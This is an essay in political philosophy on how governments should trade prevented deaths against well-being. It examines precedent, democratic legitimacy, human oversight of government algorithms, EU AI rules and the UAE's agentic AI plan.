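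This describes what judges write better than a ranking does. But "strong enough" still seems to mean strong enough given what other people would lose, so judges would still have to compare losses. It can also be unclear whether to consider the deaths themselves or each resident's risk of death. The 40 people who will die without S each have a far stronger complaint than anyone who would gain half a point of life satisfaction from W. But we could instead consider a million residents whose yearly risk of death S would cut by 40 in a million. At 250 WELLBYs per death, each would lose only 0.01 of a WELLBY without S, so the people who need W would have the stronger complaint.

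### Does precedent build up a rate?

Sales's lecture *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law* (2025) describes what restrains judges when rules leave them room for discretion. They must follow earlier rulings and give reasons that other lawyers will accept as legal ones. Higher courts can overturn their decisions, and lawyers trained in the same habits of argument criticise their judgments. These restraints don't measure anything, but they give the losing side reasoning it can challenge. The commander could read why the gates and permits had not satisfied the court, and design a route that addressed its objections.

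Precedent looks most like an exchange rate. Suppose a court upholds a barrier route that deprives villagers of 200 WELLBYs for each death it prevents, and later annuls one that deprives them of 3,000. A route at 4,000 should then fail and one at 100 should pass, but one at 1,000 could go either way. Each new ruling narrows the gap, just as each of an official's choices narrowed the range of rates consistent with her record. Precedent can also affect decisions outside court. After Beit Sourik, the commander used the court's standards to re-examine the route near the town of Modi'in Illit.

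But those standards contain no figure for security, so nobody could use them to calculate a limit. The next judge inherits a set of facts that counted: farmers cut off from their land, too few gates, no offer of other land, and an army that could hold the mountain anyway. If one of these is missing, she can distinguish the case by explaining why the earlier ruling doesn't apply. Precedents therefore work more like what Mather calls a variable hierarchy, in which one thing outranks another except in certain circumstances, and judges add circumstances as new cases arise. Sales likewise says that judges can qualify common-law rules as they apply them. An official's exchange rate, by contrast, has to stay much the same even when a programme has some new feature.

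Precedent can justify a decision in a way that an official's own record could not. The official argued in a circle when she defended a rate of 200 by pointing to her earlier choices, but a lower-court judge can cite a higher court without circularity because the law requires her to follow its ruling, whether or not she would have made it. Grant agrees that the law's authority can sometimes give a judge a conclusive reason to choose between incommensurable options. Precedent also lets the judge tell the people who lose that the courts treated others in their position the same way. The judges who decided the first case had no such ruling to follow, and if that case had concerned a higher mountain or fewer farmers, later courts might have had to draw the line elsewhere.

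## Who should make the final judgement?

Even if no model can fix how many WELLBYs a prevented death is worth, it doesn't follow that ministers should. An official could choose between S and W on her own, citizens could vote, or a ministry could automatically carry out whatever an AI system recommends. Someone could even toss a coin, which Neurath preferred to bad metaphysics. Any of these would settle the matter, so to say which of them ought to, we need a further premise about authority, the right to make decisions that bind other people. Judges who decide the first case in a line of precedents, for example, have no ruling to follow, and they are entitled to decide it only because the law gives them that power.

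### An equal say

If nobody can show that one exchange rate is correct, nobody seems entitled to impose their own. An obvious remedy is to give everyone affected by the decision an equal say. The same reasoning counts against leaving the decision to an official who applies her own rate, or to an AI system whose developers chose its training data.

A lottery is harder to rule out. Suppose 52 per cent of citizens have rates below 250 WELLBYs per prevented death and 48 per cent have rates above that. A majority vote would fund W. If the same choice came up every year and nobody changed their mind, the 48 per cent would lose every time. A lottery that gave each programme a chance equal to its support would fund S in nearly half of the years, and nobody could change the result with a bribe. But it would sometimes fund a programme that most people had rejected after hearing the arguments. Voting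 is therefore better when people listen to each other and majorities shift, but taking turns may be fairer if the same people always lose.

In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg tests the premise by imagining an undemocratic "meritocracy" that succeeds where a gridlocked US Congress fails. He thinks defences of democracy based on the intrinsic value of equal participation would then start to seem unconvincing. That would be true if the undemocratic state did better on everything, since people would be giving up lives and happiness to keep their equal say. But if it had fewer deaths and less satisfied citizens, we couldn't call it more successful without an exchange rate, and the dispute is about whose rate to use.

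### What the losers can ask for

In *Does incommensurability matter?*, Warner starts from a different premise, that a democratic government has to explain to the people who lose from a decision why it was not arbitrary. He adapts an example from the legal scholar Richard Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in which a town has to cut spending on its schools, fire service or police. In his simpler version, the town chooses between schools and police, and the council protects the police budget. Parents ask why the reasons for funding the police are better than those for funding the schools, and the council can't answer them if the two sets of reasons can't be compared.

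The council can still explain what it expected the police to achieve, and how much smaller that benefit would have had to be for the schools to get the money. It can also show that it treated last year's choice the same way. This would show that the decision wasn't a whim, though not that the police deserved the money more. Warner accepts that the council needn't explain itself to every parent, as long as a well-informed citizen could work out the explanation.

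This premise excludes the coin, because a coin toss isn't based on reasons. It also requires a decision-maker whom the losers can question and whom they or their representatives can remove or overrule. Voters can't dismiss an AI system, even if it can produce reasons, but they can dismiss the minister who uses it, provided that she accepts its decisions as her own.

### Communities that commit themselves

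Warner puts more weight on what he calls collective identity. Suppose a town could grow richer by allowing pollution that would put a little lead in the drinking water and leave one in every thousand infants in a small area mentally disabled. Warner thinks the town should ask whether it wants to be defined partly by its willingness to disable infants for money. On this view, a community partly makes its values by committing to them, much as Chang thinks a person can.

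Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, extend Chang's idea of parity from one person to many. The people with a stake in a decision have different interests and unequal power, so weighing their values becomes a political matter. Dobbe et al. distinguish uncertainty about a norm, which a machine might reduce by learning more, from cases where no agreed norm exists yet and people have to create one.

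The word "we" is dangerous here because the minority haven't committed themselves to anything, and because communities have committed themselves to terrible things. So this premise requires that everyone have an equal say to begin with and that courts protect minorities. Numbers also matter more than Warner's example suggests. If the pollution paid for a hospital that saved a hundred infants a year, most people would want to know that before deciding what kind of people they were.

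But a decision requires commitment, so even a perfect forecast of what citizens would choose is not yet a decision. Someone may correctly predict that a couple will marry, but the couple must still make that commitment themselves.

### Experts and majorities

Expertise gives forecasters a good claim to estimate how many deaths S will prevent. It gives someone a similar claim to set the exchange rate between security and well-being only if a correct rate exists and we can tell who is good at finding it.

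Some defenders of democracy think majorities might be good at finding the correct exchange rate between security and well-being. Suppose there is a correct rate and each of 1,001 voters, judging independently, has a 55 per cent chance of being right about whether it exceeds 250. The majority will then be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Nobody can check whether the voters are more likely to be right or wrong, and if several rates are permissible, there is no single correct rate for them to find.

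Wide agreement on values doesn't set an exchange rate either. John Nelson's essay *What Do We Want From AI?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Over 90 per cent supported physical safety and security as a public value, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care. People who want all three can still disagree about how much to spend on each. Nelson thinks they settle such disagreements through politics and deliberation, and that experts can't work out in advance what goals citizens will have.

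### Ministers, officials, judges and people chosen by lot

No institution satisfies all four premises. Elected ministers do best on equal say and on answering to the losers, but they often know little about the programmes. Officials know more, but they have only the authority ministers delegate to them. Judges explain their decisions carefully and can protect a minority from a majority's commitments, but most of them can't be removed by voters, and they hear only the cases people bring.

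A citizens' assembly gives everyone the same chance of a seat. Its members have time to learn the facts and don't have to win an election. But people who aren't selected have no vote in it, and they have nobody to hold responsible once it dissolves. An assembly is therefore better suited to advising on a general range of exchange rates than to deciding which programme loses funding.

An AI system might exceed all of them in expertise, but it can meet the other premises only through the people who authorise it. Could a democracy vote to give it the last word? The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argue that democracy should have priority in deciding which institutions handle which questions. Crooked Timber's *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (2013) objects that citizens could use this power to suspend democracy altogether, and that anyone who trusts them to allocate authority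 would then have no grounds to complain. The objection suggests that citizens should delegate power only if they can take it back. A law that lets parliament switch the system off isn't enough if the ministry has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

### Pildes and Anderson against Arrow

An equal say is worth less if votes don't express anything. Ingham (2013) recounts that the political scientist William Riker thought results like Arrow's theorem often made talk of "the will of the majority" empty. In the earlier example of three citizens, majorities preferred S to W, W to the privacy programme P, and P to S, so it is hard to say what the majority wanted.

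Pildes and Anderson replied in a 1990 article that Riker and others had asked too much of democracy. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings that are complete and consistent. If values are incommensurable, even a reasonable individual may have no such ranking, so a society isn't irrational for lacking one. They also argued that democratic institutions let citizens debate which reasons should count and express what they care about as a community, and denied that democracy is a device for adding up existing preferences.

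Mackie, a democratic theorist, sorts the replies to Riker into several kinds, including the argument that social choice theory is irrelevant to understanding democracy. He finds the replies sophisticated but insufficient, and thinks democrats should reject Riker's interpretation directly. Knight and Johnson add, in *The Priority of Democracy and the Burden of Justification*, that a large and diverse society can't avoid voting, so the instability of votes creates real difficulties for some accounts of democracy.

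Suppose the three citizens in the example vote on two programmes at a time and the loser drops out. A chair who wants S puts W against P first. W wins, and then S beats W. A chair who wants P starts with S against W, and a chair who wants W starts with P against S. Each chair gets the result she wants without changing anyone's mind. Pildes and Anderson are right that the citizens aren't irrational, but the chair still decides the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

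This problem calls for rules about the order of votes, set before anyone knows which programmes will be proposed. No circle can arise in a choice between S and W alone, but a direct vote on two options has another weakness because it ignores how strongly people care. If 60 per cent slightly prefer S and 40 per cent desperately need W, a referendum funds S. In a legislature, W's supporters could seek votes for W by offering to back another bill. Stearns (2012) argues that direct democracy has antidemocratic features of its own, and that recognising them helps show which questions suit it.

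### Legitimate but not fully justified

Ministers could perhaps avoid the difficulty by splitting the difference. Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, examines this idea through a story about Abraham, who wants to buy a burial plot. The seller asks for 400 pieces of silver and Abraham offers 300. They can fairly settle on 350, because there is a halfway point when both prices are in silver.

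We can see the problem by supposing that ministers can divide the budget between S and W in any proportion and that each programme's results shrink in line with its funding. Ann values a prevented death at 150 WELLBYs and wants W, while Ben values one at 400 and wants S. If a fair compromise means they give up equal amounts in WELLBYs, S should get 60 per cent of the money, because each then gives up 2,400 by their own rate. If we measure their sacrifices in prevented deaths instead, S should get 36 per cent, and each gives up 9.6. Nothing about S or W shows which unit to use. Ministers can still compromise, but as Boot says, any compromise will be partly arbitrary.

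Boot doesn't expect discussion to remove the arbitrariness, though many theorists assume that people who reason well together will converge on similar weights. He thinks they would converge if they disagreed because they lacked information, but well-informed people in the studies he cites still gave very different weights. Boot may be too pessimistic about some budgets, because a discussion that only ruled out extreme rates could leave one programme ahead at every remaining rate.

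Boot doesn't think counting votes is enough either, since a majority can be wrong and the people it outvotes may lose their health or lives. He follows the philosopher Norman Daniels, who wants the majority to give reasons that the minority can accept as relevant. The minority then at least knows that others took its claims seriously. Boot adds conditions from Habermas: everyone with something to contribute can take part, everyone has an equal voice, people speak honestly, and nobody coerces them.

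A decision made this way is legitimate, but Boot thinks it still has an "ethical deficit". The reasons for W did not outweigh the reasons for S, so the people who needed S have suffered a wrong that nobody can fully justify, even if the decision was unanimous.

A defender of democratic procedure can reply that legitimacy is all anyone can ask. If neither programme is better, no decision could have been fully justified, so it seems odd to blame ministers for not fully justifying theirs. That is a fair defence of the ministers, but a person can owe something without being at fault, as when someone breaks one promise to keep a more urgent one. If ministers fund W, the residents who wanted protection from attacks should have a stronger claim next year, and ministers should not tell them they were mistaken to want it.

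### Two arguments for human judgement

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) argues that AI could take over politics only by doing it badly. He describes politics as what remains to be done when experts have given their opinions, analysts have used all the data, and the right course still isn't clear. Algorithms need a problem that is already defined, he says, whereas politicians often disagree about what the problem is. He also thinks people cope better than machines with ambiguity and scarce information. He concedes that people are biased, but says their biases usually have a useful side.

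His description of algorithms as following binary rules and ignoring context quickly became outdated. It fits a benefits calculator much better than a language model that can suggest five ways to define a problem. If his case rested on what machines can't do, it would weaken as they improved.

It has a second part, which doesn't depend on technology. Innerarity holds that a democracy gets its legitimacy from popular authorisation, not from the quality of its decisions, even if its decisions are usually better than the alternatives. This is the premise of equal say in another form. It lets him object to a machine that chooses wisely between S and W, not only to one that chooses badly.

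Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming and William Lehr of MIT make a similar argument about courts in a paper discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They say a case can be hard because its facts are new and the law didn't anticipate them, because the legal standard is too imprecise to show which side of the line the facts fall on, or because judges have to weigh interests that have no common metric. They argue that an algorithm can decide a case only if someone has already fixed the relevant values, whereas in a hard case fixing them is the judge's task. They say that more capable AI won't change this.

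Alston and Lehr think the final judgement in hard cases should stay with people, even after considering the possibility that AI might develop something like values through training. A sceptic will ask why a language model can't set values while deciding, as judges do, since it need not start with a settled exchange rate either.

Their other conclusion, which is more useful for a government, is that handing a hard case to a machine moves the political choice from the courtroom to the people who design and govern the system. If a ministry buys a model that values a prevented death at 300 WELLBYs, somebody chose the training data, the instructions and the tests that led to 300, probably without a public hearing.

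### What delegation would improve

People are inconsistent. An official might choose differently between S and W for two identical towns because a terrorist attack happened between the two decisions. A minister who hears mainly from police chiefs may overlook the needs of people with depression. Alston and Lehr accept that AI could reduce bias and random variation in legal decisions, and a system with a stable exchange rate would do the same for budget decisions.

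Speed matters too, because if a dam may fail tonight, nobody has time to convene an assembly on how much disruption an evacuation is worth. People can also be pressured, as when Britain raised its threshold for new medicines in a trade deal with the United States.

These are good reasons to fix a rate in advance and apply it to everyone, but weaker reasons to let a machine choose it. A spreadsheet with a published figure of 280 would treat the two towns alike, work as fast as anyone needed, and be unaffected by lobbying over a particular case. Lobbyists would turn to whoever set the figure, but they would also do that if an AI system set it, and the AI system's rate might be harder for outsiders to see.

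Automated systems can also spread a mistake quickly. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, give three examples. A Dutch system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts, and a Royal Commission later called it "neither fair nor legal". In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms replaced nurses' assessments and cut some disabled people's home care by 20 to 50 per cent.

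All three systems applied eligibility rules, so we can learn little from them about whether a machine could weigh security against well-being. But they do show that an error in software harms thousands of families, where the same error by a caseworker would harm one. A wrong exchange rate in a national model would also affect thousands of people, and nobody could prove it was wrong.

### Is a signature enough?

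Governments usually respond to such worries by requiring a person to approve what the system recommends. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without making them safer. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies show that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review.

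Oversight can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong. An official who reviews them corrects one in five of the wrong ones, but also overrides 2 per cent of the 9,500 right ones. She removes 100 errors and adds 190, so there are 590 errors instead of 500, and she is responsible for them because she signed off on the decisions.

It isn't clear that people defer to machines more than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments on this question. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whatever its source, but this did not recur among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the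 childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made those officials unusually careful. If people defer to both equally, replacing a human adviser with a machine doesn't make deference worse, but it doesn't make an official's signature a real check on the advice either.

For a choice like S or W, the official has to make a judgement rather than catch an error, because a rate of 280 isn't wrong in the way that a false accusation of fraud is. Her signature means something only if she could have decided otherwise. She needs to know that the break-even rate is 250 and that reasonable people disagree about rates on both sides of it. Ideally, she would write down her own choice and reasons before seeing the recommendation. If she then signs 500 recommendations in a row without changing any, an auditor should check whether she is making the decisions herself.

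### The European rules

Two European laws require human involvement in some automated decisions. As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for certain contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can't always avoid the rule by having an employee pass the score on.

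Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. An amending law delayed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

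Systems already in service on those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are exempt only until August 2030, according to the timeline from FPF (2026), a privacy think tank. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also ensure that the people overseeing them are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo is unimpressed by the changes for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

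Neither law would do much to protect the people who lose W. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, while S and W are programmes for whole populations. The AI Act's high-risk list probably doesn't cover a model that ranks budget proposals either. A European government could therefore let a model set the exchange rate between security and well-being without breaking either law, although it would need a person's approval to deny one applicant a benefit.

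### AI agents in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards giving AI a formal part in government. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying that the systems are for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government set a two-year deadline and will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology.

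The first phase is more modest than the announcement. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026), it covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and each minister heads their ministry's team. Services such as permit renewal rarely require anyone to weigh lives against life satisfaction. In August, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quoted an official, Huda Al Hashimi, describing the project's principle as "Human leads, AI enables".

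A system announced in September comes closer to choices like S and W. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes a Cabinet AI Advisor with 32 specialised assistants. They analyse policies and legislation, take account of national priorities and past cabinet decisions, and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject. Ministers still decide, but the national priorities don't specify an exchange rate, so the assistants, or whoever instructs them, have to supply one whenever two priorities conflict.

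Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the whole plan reckless, and object especially to judging ministries by how quickly they adopt AI. That objection seems right where ministers are supposed to check the system, because a minister who is assessed on adopting AI quickly has a reason not to send the system's recommendations back. *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), from the OECD's AI incident monitor, is more measured. It classes the plan as a hazard because the plan could plausibly lead to harm, and notes no sign that any has occurred.

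In November the UAE cabinet approved a strategy that aims, among other things, to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). Quality could mean fewer mistakes when the output is a permit, but someone would first have to define a better answer when it is advice on whether to spend more on policing or on mental health. Voters in the UAE can't remove the cabinet, so the premise of equal say already counts against its decisions, with or without AI. In a country with competitive elections, the same system would put at risk the say that citizens currently have.

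### Dividing the work

Schneier (2025), in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, suggests leaving questions of fact to machines, once they are better at them, and conflicts between values to people. He imagines people working out the rules while machines apply them and send back the hard cases. This is a sensible starting point, but some tasks involve both facts and values. Deciding where to put the zero on a life-satisfaction scale looks technical, but it can reverse the choice between S and W, so it helps to name who is responsible for each task.

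Parliament should choose the criteria, after ministers have consulted the people affected. If nobody lists privacy or freedom from fear as a criterion, the later analysis will leave it out. Analysts should then estimate the effects, using AI wherever it predicts better than they do. They should work outside the ministries that are competing for the money, report ranges where the evidence is weak, and flag technical choices that change the ranking of the options.

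A citizens' assembly could propose the permissible range of exchange rates, and parliament could vote on it, say every five years. Parliament should vote before anyone has drawn up that year's programmes, or members will choose the range that favours their own. Suppose the range is 150 to 400 WELLBYs per prevented death. If the same programme is better at every rate in the range, officials or software can approve it without consulting a minister. A minister who answers to parliament would decide on proposals whose break-even rates fall inside the range, which would be about 11 per cent of them if the rates were spread as in the earlier example. For emergencies, the minister should choose a rate in advance and let officials apply it.

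Courts would keep a smaller role. They could strike down a decision that ignored one of parliament's measures, chose a dominated programme, or made the same minority bear the losses year after year.

With a break-even rate of 250, both S and W would reach the minister. Suppose she funds S. She should publish the estimates, the range, any recommendation she received from an AI system, and her reasons, which might be that residents can't protect themselves from attacks while some of W's beneficiaries can get help elsewhere. She should also say what W's beneficiaries have lost, whether they will have priority next year, and what would have changed her mind. If she would still have chosen S at 36 prevented deaths but not at 35, her rate is between about 278 and 286. If she then rejects a new flood barrier next year that would sacrifice 260 WELLBYs per prevented death, the people living behind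 the old barrier can ask her why she didn't apply the same rate to them.
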